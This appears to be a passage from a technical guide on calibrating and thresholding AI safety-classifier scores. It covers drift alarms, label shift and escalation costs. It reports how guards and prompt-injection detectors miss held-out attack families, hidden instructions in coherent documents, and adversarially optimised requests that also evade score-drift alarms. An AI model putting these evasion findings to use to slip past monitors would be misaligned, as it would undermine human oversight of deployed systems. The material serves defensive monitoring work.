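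Brier = Σ w(pₖ − rₖ)² − Σ w(rₖ − π)² + π(1 − π)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' harm rates vary around the overall harm rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate. The refinement loss from the earlier two-part split equals uncertainty minus resolution.

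A strictly increasing map changes each pₖ but leaves the same items grouped together, so every rₖ stays the same. Only reliability can change. In the example, reliability and resolution are both zero and the Brier score is 0.21. A guard that gave the two kinds of question their true risks would have a resolution of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.1475. No recalibration of the single score can achieve that. (When a program computes the terms over fixed bins, the measured resolution can shift slightly, because items move between bins.)

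Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, used this decomposition, which Murphy published in 1973, to compare scores that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Google's small gemma-2-2b-it model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and got 81% right. The scores included those from a probe (a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations), the average probability of the answer's tokens, those from the typed-decision model Laya, gemma's grade of its own answer in a second call, and the confidence gemma stated with its answer. The last column of the table gives the largest share of answers that a system could accept automatically using each score, with at least 95% of the accepted answers correct.

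| Score | AUROC | Resolution | ECE, raw → Platt | Brier, raw → Platt | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.064 | 0.22 → 0.006 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.029 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Self-grading call | 0.72 | 0.029 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.012 | 0.07 → 0.009 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.0% |

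An operator choosing by raw ECE would have rejected the probe, which had the worst calibration of the five. Its raw Brier score was no better than a constant prediction of 81% would get, because its large calibration error cancelled out its resolution. Platt scaling removed nearly all of that error. It brought the other scores to about the same ECE, but couldn't give them the probe's resolution. Alves and Vermeersch trained the probe on about 75,000 labelled answers, mostly from the same dataset as the test questions, which was an advantage the other scores lacked. All five scores predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful, but the same decomposition applies to any binary label.

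### Saturated scores

A guard has very little resolution when nearly all its scores are zero or one. Suppose a guard gives p = 1 to 900 of 1,000 harmful items and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, and p = 0 to everything else. Changing the two scores to 0.9 and 0.1 makes the guard perfectly calibrated. But if the operator may flag only 1% of harmless items, no threshold is useful, because flagging every item scored 0.9 gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and any higher threshold flags nothing. With this score, the operator can do no better than flag a random tenth of the items scored 0.9, which catches 90 harmful items instead of 900.

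In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard gave scores that were nearly all zero or one, and it lost about nine-tenths of its recall this way at a 1% false-alarm budget. Comparing verdicts alone would have missed the problem, because the guard's average F1 on harmful responses was 76.6, close to the 77.3 of ResponseGuard, the 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label.

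A likely cause is that the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the guard reaches the verdict token. The token's probability then measures how clearly the verdict follows from the reasoning, so it can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. ResponseGuard's scores were spread out enough to select doubtful cases. When it referred the least confident half of items elsewhere, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. However, the evidence for a general difference between the two designs is weak. The ResponseGuard study tested only one reasoning guard, the two guards had different base models and training objectives, and the study gives no recall for ResponseGuard at the 1% budget.

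An operator who finds saturated scores should first check the logits for differences that rounding p removed. If that doesn't help, the operator could sample the reasoning several times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score. This would help little with this guard, because two samples disagreed on only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of image items, so most items would still score zero or one. Each sample also took about ten seconds.

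Confidence stated in words can cause a milder version of the problem. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the self-grading call produced only 13 distinct scores over 10,705 answers, and the stated confidence only 8. Because so few thresholds were possible, the self-grading call accepted the same 0.5% of answers at accuracy targets of 90%, 95% and 97%. Platt scaling changes the 13 values but can't increase the number of distinct scores.

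### Low calibration error without useful confidence

Sometimes scores are spread out but have almost no relation to the model's mistakes. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that picks an answer by comparing numerical representations of the question and the candidates. Five tests asked it to choose the best of two or four responses, and a sixth, HaluEval, asked whether a response contained invented facts. The study held out 30% of the data for calibration and fitted both a single temperature for all six tests and a separate one for each. The last column gives the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates CLM's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

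| Test | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, shared T | ECE, own T | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.549 | 0.235 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.587 |
| RewardBench 2, four options | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.609 |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 0.593 | 0.283 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.602 |
| RM-Bench | 0.508 | 0.343 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.487 |
| JudgeBench | 0.475 | 0.354 | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.552 |
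| HaluEval | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.495 |

The shared temperature cut ECE by a factor of four to eight. But on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, confidence ranked the errors no better than chance after correction for multiple tests. On HaluEval, CLM gave the same answer to every item.

Both results can hold because the temperature was 20.1, the highest value the search allowed. Dividing the logits by 20.1 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.54 when there are two options. CLM was right about half the time in those tests, so moving every confidence close to 0.5 made it nearly calibrated. That change does not help identify which verdicts are wrong. With two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the confidences, so the AUROC for errors must have been the same before scaling. With four options, scaling can change that order.

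Nandakishore then tried using the calibrated confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which items to escalate to a stronger judge. On five of the six tests, no threshold chosen on the calibration data kept the error among accepted verdicts to 10%. In the cascade with the stronger judge, the threshold that kept 97% of that judge's accuracy on the calibration data escalated between 92% and 100% of test items. On RM-Bench, the cascade was right on 74.1% of items, compared with 74.9% when escalating the same share at random.

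Most guards are far more accurate than CLM, so few would fail this badly on ordinary traffic. A guard can still be close to chance on a hard subset, such as disguised requests, while its pooled results look good. The operator should therefore report the AUROC for detecting errors from confidence alongside the ECE, and compare any escalation rule with escalating the same number of items at random.

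### Separate maps for harm categories and languages

The limits above apply to maps that use only the score. If the operator also knows each item's harm category or language, they can use a separate map for each group. In the earlier example, one map would move the chemistry questions from 0.30 to 0.05, and another would move the questions about locked accounts from 0.30 to 0.55. The operator could then allow the chemistry questions automatically. AUROC over the 2,000 questions would rise from 0.5 to 0.80, even though each map preserves the order of scores within its group.

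Calibration errors in different groups can offset each other in a pooled reliability diagram, so the operator should draw one diagram per group before deciding whether the groups need separate calibration maps.

Multicalibration extends the idea to a chosen list of groups that may overlap, such as languages, harm categories and long prompts. It requires p′ to match the observed harm rate within every group, at every level of p′. A common fitting method starts with the pooled map. For each group and each range of p′, the program compares the average p′ with the harm rate on the calibration set. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it adds the difference to p′ for those items, and it repeats this until every difference is within the tolerance. A correction of size δ to a share w of the items lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by wδ², so the process has to stop. For example, correcting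 a tenth of the items by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.00025.

Fitting a separate map for each language requires more labels. Split evenly over ten languages, 100 harmful items leave only 10 per map, which raises the likely error in the odds of harm from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 1.9. Restoring the original precision takes about 1,000 harmful items, which means labelling 100,000 random items if 1% of traffic is harmful. Separate maps for every combination of ten languages and twenty harm categories would require 200 groups, most of which would have almost no harmful items.

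Giving CLM a separate temperature for each test cut its ECE on HaluEval from 0.060 to 0.009 and also helped on both versions of RewardBench 2, but it raised ECE on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.083. JudgeBench probably had too few labels, since the confidence interval for CLM's accuracy there was about twice as wide as on RewardBench.

A compromise is to share the slope across groups and let only the intercept vary:

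p′ = σ(az + b + c_g)

Here c_g is the correction for group g. Adding a penalty proportional to c_g² to the loss keeps the correction near zero in groups with few labels and allows a larger one where the labels support it. An operator with a few hundred harmful items could start by grouping items by language or broad category, then keep the corrections only if they lower NLL on held-out items.

Using a separate map for each group also requires knowing the group when the guard makes its decision. A language detector or the guard's own category label can be wrong, so the operator has to fit the maps on the detected groups instead of the true ones. Users can also choose their group, so if the map lowers scores for chemistry homework, attackers have a reason to present their requests as homework. Having a map for each known type of attack does not help with an unseen type. Within a group, harmful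 and harmless items with the same score remain tied, and separating them requires a better guard or another source of information about the item.

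## When live traffic differs from the held-out data

A calibration map fitted on held-out labels is accurate only for traffic that resembles the held-out items. Over time, harm becomes more or less common, attackers try new methods, users write in other languages, and operators rewrite their policies. If only the prevalence of harm changes, adding a constant to the logit corrects the map exactly. The other changes require new labels, and sometimes a better classifier.

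### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Suppose the mix of harmful and harmless items changes, but the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. In the Bayes formula for the log-odds of harm, only the prior term then changes. If the prevalence was π₀ in the calibration set and is π₁ in live traffic, then

new logit = calibrated logit + ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

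The last term is zero for a map fitted on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. If 1% of live traffic is harmful, the middle term is −4.60. An item with p′ = 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, so its new logit is −2.40 and its new probability is 0.083. If 0.1% of live traffic were harmful, the new probability would be 0.009.

The correction changes only b in a Platt map, not a. It also works for a map whose calibration set contains extra harmful items from other sources, as long as their scores are distributed like those of harmful items in live traffic. The correction changes the raw score at which a threshold on p′ falls. For example, blocking at p′ ≥ 0.5 on balanced data blocks items whose calibrated logit, before the correction, is at least 0, but at 1% prevalence that logit must be at least 4.60.

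The operator has to apply the correction after recalibrating. If a guard outputs z = 6 and its fitted temperature is 4, dividing by the temperature first gives 1.5, and subtracting the correction of 4.60 then gives −3.10, or a probability of 0.04. Subtracting first and then dividing gives 0.35, or a probability of 0.59.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

A labelled random audit gives the new prevalence directly. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that needs only the guard's probabilities on live items. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps:

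1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every live item's probability for the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood it maximises is concave, so it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

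Suppose a guard calibrated on balanced data outputs only two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. It gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. In live traffic, 18% of items get 0.9. The successive estimates of the harmful share are 50%, 24%, 16%, 13% and 12%, and they settle at 10%. This is correct, because if 10% of traffic is harmful, then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items get 0.9.

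An older method uses the error rates measured on the held-out data. If the guard flags a share f of live traffic,

π₁ = (f − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, again 10%. This method doesn't need calibrated probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that Saerens and colleagues found EM worked better in their experiments than either this method or leaving the probabilities uncorrected. Both methods are sensitive to small errors when harm is rare. With a miss rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a prevalence of 1%, a guard flags 5.85% of traffic. If the false-alarm rate on live traffic is 6% but the formula still uses 5%, it puts the prevalence at 2.2%, more than double the true value.

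*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that EM converges to the true prevalence only if the classifier is completely calibrated, and that the original method also assumes a reasonably accurate classifier. Temperature scaling often fails to calibrate the classifier completely because it has no intercept. In the earlier example of a guard whose logits are all 2 too high, half the items are harmful, but the temperature-scaled probabilities average 0.678. Starting from a prevalence of 50%, EM raises its estimate to 68% in the first step and ends at 100%, although the traffic hasn't changed.

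Alexandari and colleagues found this kind of bias in image classifiers and got their best results after adding an intercept for each class, which is the same as Platt scaling when there are two classes. They also recommend using the average predicted probability on the held-out set as the old prevalence, instead of the share of positive labels. EM's estimate then stays the same when the traffic hasn't changed. With ordinary Platt scaling, the average probability and the share of positive labels are equal.

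*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) shows that EM still finds the true prevalence when the score distributions of harmful and benign items both change, as long as their ratio at every score stays the same. A new attack whose items score low breaks this condition. Suppose 10,000 items arrive at the two-score guard, 1,000 of them harmful, and then attackers add 1,000 harmful items that all score 0.1. The true prevalence rises from 10% to 18%, but the share of items scoring 0.9 falls, so the estimated prevalence drops to 8%. The correction then lowers every item's estimated probability of being harmful during an attack.

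### Changes in content and language

If 1,000 extra items a day start arriving at p′ = 0.05, they may be homework questions or a disguised attack. A map that uses only the score gives both the same probability, so it can't be right in both cases. A correction learned on old data may therefore fail on new content.

In a 2019 comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that networks that temperature scaling had calibrated well on clean images became poorly calibrated as image corruption increased. Guard models behave similarly. The temperatures that Liu and colleagues fitted on XSTest left large calibration errors on jailbreak prompts, and Llama Guard's calibration error depended on which model had written the response.

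A change of language can shift a classifier's scores even when the meaning stays the same. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier on English posts and chose its thresholds using another 738. The classifier allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. They then tested it on 3,017 posts, both in English and in a generated mixture of Tamil and English.

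| | English | Tamil–English |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The decision changed for 26.5% of the posts. Fewer hateful posts got through in the mixed language, which looks like an improvement on safety alone, but reviewers would have had more than twice as much work. A single program generated all the mixed-language posts, and the researchers removed about a quarter of its output during quality checks, so the results could differ for posts by real bilingual users.

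### Attack families held out of every fit

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested a classifier on kinds of attack absent from all its data. In their setting, a fast model reads every request to a website and either allows it or escalates it to a slower examination. They inserted published attack strings from seven families into real browsing requests. For each test, they removed one family from the training data, the calibration set and the data for choosing thresholds. They then fitted Platt scaling with harmful and harmless requests weighted equally, so the probabilities below assume that half of all requests are harmful.

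The clearest failure was on path traversal, an attack that uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the permitted folder. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a detector, gave between 37% and 60% of the held-out traversal requests an attack probability below 0.05. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the known families, so the usual test on familiar attacks would not have revealed this failure. For Log4Shell, an attack on a common logging library, the share below 0.05 was 12% to 51% over seven runs. For cross-site scripting, it was 3%.

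Switching to temperature scaling or isotonic regression didn't remove the misses. Whenever these maps were calibrated on the known families, the trained detectors still gave 20% to 33% of held-out attacks a probability below 0.05. Many of the held-out attacks had scores that belonged almost entirely to harmless requests in the calibration set, so each map converted those scores to low probabilities. Some of these attacks still scored above most harmless requests, so a rule based on rank caught some of the attacks that the probabilities missed.

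Kisielewicz and colleagues tested such a rule with a threshold that escalated 5% of harmless traffic. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of traversal requests when it had trained on traversal, but an average of 55% when it hadn't. For an n-gram model, which counts short character sequences, the share fell from 97% to 2%. Adding a second signal, based on how far a request's internal representation lay from the training data, raised the share of traversal requests escalated in one ModernBERT run from 81% to 87% and changed the share for the other families by at most 4 percentage points.

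Two commercial models not trained on the study's data did far better. Jev, from TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, return a probability as the answer to a question about a request. Each escalated at least 97.6% of every family within the same 5% budget, but the attack strings are public, so both models may have been exposed to them before release. Nine exploits published after Jev's release provide a cleaner test. Jev escalated all nine, but with so few examples, its true escalation rate could be as low as 66%.

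Jev was less reliable when the harmless traffic changed. It gave a probability above 0.5 to 92% of the harmless requests in an older synthetic dataset. It also escalated 37% of requests that had the form of recent exploits but had ordinary values in place of the attack, against a budget of 5%. An operator who refits after an attack therefore needs fresh harmless requests as well as examples of the attack.

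### Telling a misplaced threshold from a lost ranking

A new intercept or threshold helps when new content shifts all the scores but leaves their ranking intact, not when it destroys the ranking. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found both outcomes among prompt-injection detectors. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then tested it on documents with an instruction hidden at the end. Each instruction told the model to do something the user hadn't asked for, such as replying in code or in another language.

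The table shows the results with the old threshold and with a threshold chosen again on the harmless documents, also at 1% false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms, old threshold | Missed, old threshold | Missed, new threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% | 0.42 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 0.63 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 0.59 |
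| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 80.5% | – | 0.91 |

Resetting the threshold made the first three detectors miss more attacks, because the old threshold had caught some only by flagging far too many harmless documents. Their AUROC is near or below 0.5, so no threshold or recalibration map would help much. Coherent surrounding text was enough to make ProtectAI-v2 miss an instruction. In a controlled test, the same kind of instruction scored 0.600 on average inside 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 inside a coherent document of equal length.

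The fourth detector, a general-purpose model asked whether the input contained an injection, still ranked the documents well, with an AUROC of 0.91. Biswas attributes its misses entirely to the threshold. The detector's false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves room to lower the threshold, but the AUROC doesn't determine how many attacks it would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Biswas also argues that pooled calibration error hides the error on attacks. On another set of documents, which contained scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. He is right that the pooled figure gives no assurance, but even a calibrated classifier can have a large error on harmful items alone. Only 60 of those 838 documents contained attacks, so a classifier that gave every document p = 0.072 would be calibrated and still have an error of 0.928 on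 the attacks. Adding a reviewer, as Lan and colleagues did, can't recover attacks that the detector scores low enough to allow, because the reviewer never sees them.

### A changed definition of harm

When an operator rewrites the policy, the same items with the same scores get different labels. A new intercept can make the guard stricter or more lenient overall, but it can't pick out the items that a new clause covers. The guard's internal activations may contain the information needed to identify those items.

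*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains two probes on those activations, one using items a guard had called safe and the other using items it had called unsafe. Each probe has its own Platt map and estimates the probability that the guard's verdict agrees with the operator's policy. If that probability is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying the written policy.

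The method raised agreement with the policy for all three guards on both datasets. Beaver, a guard that outputs a single harm score, improved the most, from 78.7% to 92.0%. Depending on the guard and dataset, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the guard had let through. Beaver also blocked more harmless items, 8.8%, up from 1.8%.

Sandoval and Topcu then looked at a clause that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver hadn't been trained on this kind of clause. On one dataset, their recall on it was about 12 percentage points lower than on the clauses they had been trained on, and the probes reduced the gap to less than 2 points. On the other dataset, a gap remained. WildGuard, which had been trained on the clause, already caught 91% of violations on the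 first dataset and gained nothing from the probes.

A probe that used only the guard's score recovered much of the overall agreement, but in every comparison it caught a smaller share of the harmful items the guard had missed, by 9 to 49 percentage points. The guard had given those items confident "safe" scores, much like the scores of harmless items. Using a separate Platt map for each verdict changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points, whereas using separate probes improved it by 0.8 to 5.3 points. The gain therefore came from new information about each item, which operators can get only by running the guard on their own hardware.

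### Score-drift alarms and what they cannot see

A drift alarm compares recent scores with a reference sample and needs no labels. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, over all scores x, between the shares of recent and reference items scoring at or below x. The alarm goes off when the statistic exceeds a limit set on unchanged traffic.

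Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of new content, including paraphrases, jailbreaks and mixed languages. The alarm eventually sounded in all 800. He counted 86.8% as valid detections, excluding those where the alarm came before the change or also sounded on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 items, the average delay was 40 items. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 10% of unchanged streams set off false alarms, and each stream was only 500 items long.

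These tests were easy because the stream switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the KS alarm reached an 80% detection rate only when the changed share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, reached that rate at 4%, the lowest share in the simulation, after about 930 items. On a service with 100,000 items a week, that is less than two hours. When Leong added code, creative writing and conversations to the harmless prompts, the KS alarm's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, so the operator has to set the alarm's limit on a representative mix of traffic.

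Sandoval and Topcu tested a more gradual change. In each of 100 campaigns, they raised the share of items from a new harm category from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. An alarm based on their probes' estimates of the guard's errors detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 11.5%, when about 420 items from the new category would have arrived. It also went off on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A KS alarm on the scores detected all 100 campaigns too, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in 90 streams. An operator without access to the guard's activations would therefore have lost little by using the KS alarm.

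An alarm that monitors classifier scores doesn't detect attacks that score like harmless traffic. Leong streamed 22 harmful requests through a classifier, each with a computer-optimised ending that made that classifier call it safe. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A new policy doesn't set off the alarm either, because it changes which labels are correct without changing the scores.

Repeatedly updating the reference traffic can also hide a change. Sandoval and Topcu added each detected campaign to the reference traffic before starting the next one, and in two of five such sequences a later campaign set off no alarm. If labelling starts only after an alarm, nobody finds out whether the new items are harmful, so a random audit of allowed traffic has to continue even when there is no alarm. An alarm can also have a harmless cause, such as a new group of users, so it is a reason to label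 a sample before changing anything.

### Refitting from fresh labels

The cheapest refit keeps the old a and b and adds one number, c, to every calibrated logit. With a random sample of fresh labels, the best c makes the predicted and observed numbers of harmful items equal:

Σ σ(az + b + c) = N₊

Suppose the operator labels 300 items that all have p′ near 0.02. The old map predicts 6 harmful items, and annotators find 15. Then c = 0.95, which multiplies the odds of harm by 2.6. With so few harmful items, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 1.5 to 4.3. The estimate is precise enough to show that risk has risen, but not to set a strict allow threshold.

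Adjusting c alone is right if prevalence has changed or if every logit has moved by the same amount. It can make calibration worse when a new attack affects only some scores. Suppose 10,000 items have p′ = 0.01 and 1,000 have p′ = 0.5, both values are correct, and then 400 disguised attacks replace harmless items in the first group.

| Old p′ | Items | Now harmful | p′ after adding c |
|---|---|---|---|
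| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5% | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 50% | 73% |

The total is now right, but the low-scoring items are nearly twice as risky as p′ implies, and p′ now overstates the risk of the high-scoring ones, which hadn't changed.

The operator should therefore compare predicted and observed harm in at least two ranges of p′ before choosing c. If the errors differ between ranges, the slope also needs refitting, which requires more labels spread across the range of scores. If AUROC on the fresh labels has fallen sharply, the operator should use the labels to improve the guard.

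Sandoval and Topcu tested a larger repair, refitting the probes and their Platt maps after each of 100 alarms. They made up to four attempts per alarm, each with 300 new labels, and used another 300 labels for checking. They accepted 79 of the repairs, which used a median of 600 labels. The standard was loose, because a repair passed if recall and false alarms were no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change, and the standard error of each recall measurement was 3 to 7 points. Only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs improved recall over the old probe. Using every label the dataset could supply raised the number accepted from 79 to 87, and the other 13 never passed. In one of those 13 cases, they fine-tuned the guard itself and refitted the probe, which met the old standard in all five training runs.

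### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction gives an error guarantee without calibrated probabilities. The method sorts the scores of n harmful items held out from training from lowest to highest. To let through at most a share α of harmful items, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and allows only items that score below it. With 199 harmful items and α = 5%, k is 10. A new harmful item is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it scores below the threshold with probability at most 10/200, or 5%.

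The argument requires exchangeability, meaning the new item could have swapped places with any of the 199 without changing the probabilities. An attack from a new family doesn't meet this requirement. Even without new attacks, the guarantee is only an average over all harmful items, so a family that makes up 2% of them could get through every time without breaking the 5% limit.

Kisielewicz and colleagues set α = 5% and applied such a rule together with a matching threshold for harmless requests. The table shows the share of attacks allowed.

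| Model | Known families | Held-out path traversal | Held-out Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Clef | 3.5% | 9% | 3% |
| ModernBERT | 1.2% | 65% | 43% |
| n-gram model | 4.7% | 90% | 80% |

All four models stayed within the limit on known families, but ModernBERT exceeded it thirteenfold on held-out traversal. Recalibrating first would have made no difference, because the rule uses only the order of the scores.

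In theory, an operator can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. Leong set these weights using a second classifier, trained to distinguish old items from new ones by their internal representations. For three of his four guards, the classifier separated the two groups so completely that every old item got the same minimum weight, and the weighting had almost no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped. For Llama Guard 3 on jailbreak prompts, the share of items for which the method kept the true label as a possibility rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the target of 90%.

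That improvement may have little practical value. Leong didn't measure how often the method kept both labels as possible answers. That outcome counts as a success, but it sends the item to review. His calibration items were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so reweighting the old items couldn't show how harmful items score. The operator needs labelled examples of the new harm to find that out.

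## Setting thresholds to allow, block or escalate

Once p′ is calibrated, the operator still has to decide which values lead to allowing, blocking or escalating. That depends on how much harm mistakes cause and how much effort reviews take. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to decide. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of using the probabilities to calculate the expected loss from each decision and choosing the decision with the lowest.

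### Thresholds from costs

Let C_miss be the cost of allowing a harmful item, C_false the cost of blocking a harmless one, and C_review the cost of one review. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs for an item with probability of harm p are

allow: p × C_miss
block: (1 − p) × C_false
escalate: C_review

Allowing has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is below C_review/C_miss. Blocking has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is above 1 − C_review/C_false. The escalation band lies between these two thresholds.

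If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, the guard should allow items with a probability of harm below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and escalate the rest. Without reviewers, it would have a single threshold at C_false/(C_miss + C_false), which is 1/101 or about 0.0099, and it would block an item with a 2% chance of being harmful. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Most of the escalation range lies above 0.0099, so reviewers in this example would mainly clear harmless items that the guard would otherwise block.

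The band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires

C_review < C_miss × C_false / (C_miss + C_false)

Here the limit is 0.990. Bao-Gang Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the same limit and credits it to Pietraszek. Elkan's simpler test rules out an action if some other action costs no more, whether the item is harmful or harmless. With three actions, this test can miss a useless one. For example, a review that costs 0.995 passes the test because it costs less than allowing a harmful item and less than blocking a harmless one. But at every value of p, either allowing or blocking has a lower expected cost than review.

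Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found the reject band empty in four of the seven sets of costs he tried on a neural network that predicted diabetes. Declining to decide cost 12.5 and gave up the benefit of a correct decision, so it was worthwhile only in the three settings where missing a case of diabetes cost 100 or more. In the setting with the costliest errors, rejection improved the average utility from −40.0 to −26.1, but the system made no decision on more than half the patients. The test set had only about 77 patients.

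Tortorella set both thresholds from the ROC curve, without calibrated probabilities. The curve's slope at a given score is the ratio of that score's frequency among positive cases to its frequency among negative ones. Multiplying the slope by the prior odds gives the odds that a case with that score is positive. This amounts to calibrating the score at the two thresholds, and it requires the same labels as full calibration.

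Only the ratios between costs affect the thresholds, so the operator doesn't need to put a price on harm in money. They can instead judge, for example, that letting one harmful answer through is as bad as blocking 100 harmless requests. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. He criticises a well-known credit dataset that sets the cost of denying a loan at 0 for a bad customer and 1 for a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The dataset's compilers counted the lost profit on the good customer as a cost but also treated a repaid loan as costing nothing. An operator makes the same mistake by counting a user's satisfaction as a benefit of allowing a harmless request and its loss as an additional cost of blocking one.

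According to Bao-Gang Hu, Chow's rule assumed the same penalty for both kinds of error and a single penalty for every rejection. The review band is then symmetric around 0.5, so the rule sends the least confident verdicts to review. This is no longer the best rule when the penalty for a miss is 100 times that for a false alarm. The confidence-based review rule in *BanglaVeilGuard* would also never send anything to review in a guard with only two classes. Any prompt below the refusal threshold of 0.43 would have a "safe" probability above 0.57, which exceeds the rule's confidence limit of 0.55 for review.

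### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer lets through a share β of the harmful items they see and blocks a share α of the harmless ones. Escalation then costs

C_review + p × β × C_miss + (1 − p) × α × C_false

Comparing this with the costs of allowing and blocking gives new thresholds:

allow below (C_review + αC_false) / ((1 − β)C_miss + αC_false)
block above ((1 − α)C_false − C_review) / ((1 − α)C_false + βC_miss)

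The table uses the same costs as before.

| Reviewer | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Blocks 10% of harmless items | 0.006 | 0.444 |
| Lets through 5% of harmful items | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Both | 0.006 | 0.068 |

The upper threshold falls sharply because the reviewer misses some harmful items. Each harmful item sent to review now adds an expected loss of 5 from misses alone, ten times the loss assigned to the review itself. At p = 0.30, the expected loss is 0.70 for blocking and 2.07 for escalating. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.5 would send reviewers many items that the guard should block.

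Escalation is worthwhile for some items only if

C_review < (1 − α − β) × C_miss × C_false / (C_miss + C_false)

With these costs, the band disappears once α and β add up to about 0.495. Even with C_review at zero, if α is 0.10 and β is 0.05, the band runs only from 0.001 to 0.153, and the guard should still block above 0.153 without review.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send them home or order an imperfect test. Pauker and Kassirer described two thresholds for this choice, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. The doctor rules out the disease if its probability is below the testing threshold, and starts treatment without the test if it is above the test-treatment threshold. Both thresholds depend on the test's sensitivity and specificity, which correspond to a reviewer's 1 − β and 1 − α.

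The formulas assume that a reviewer's error rates don't depend on the guard's score. This is often doubtful, because a request that confuses the guard may well confuse the reviewer too. If β is 0.20 instead of 0.05 for items near the top of the band, the upper threshold falls to 0.019. The operator should measure α and β on items close to each threshold, since rates averaged over all traffic will include many easy cases.

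### Policies with more than three actions

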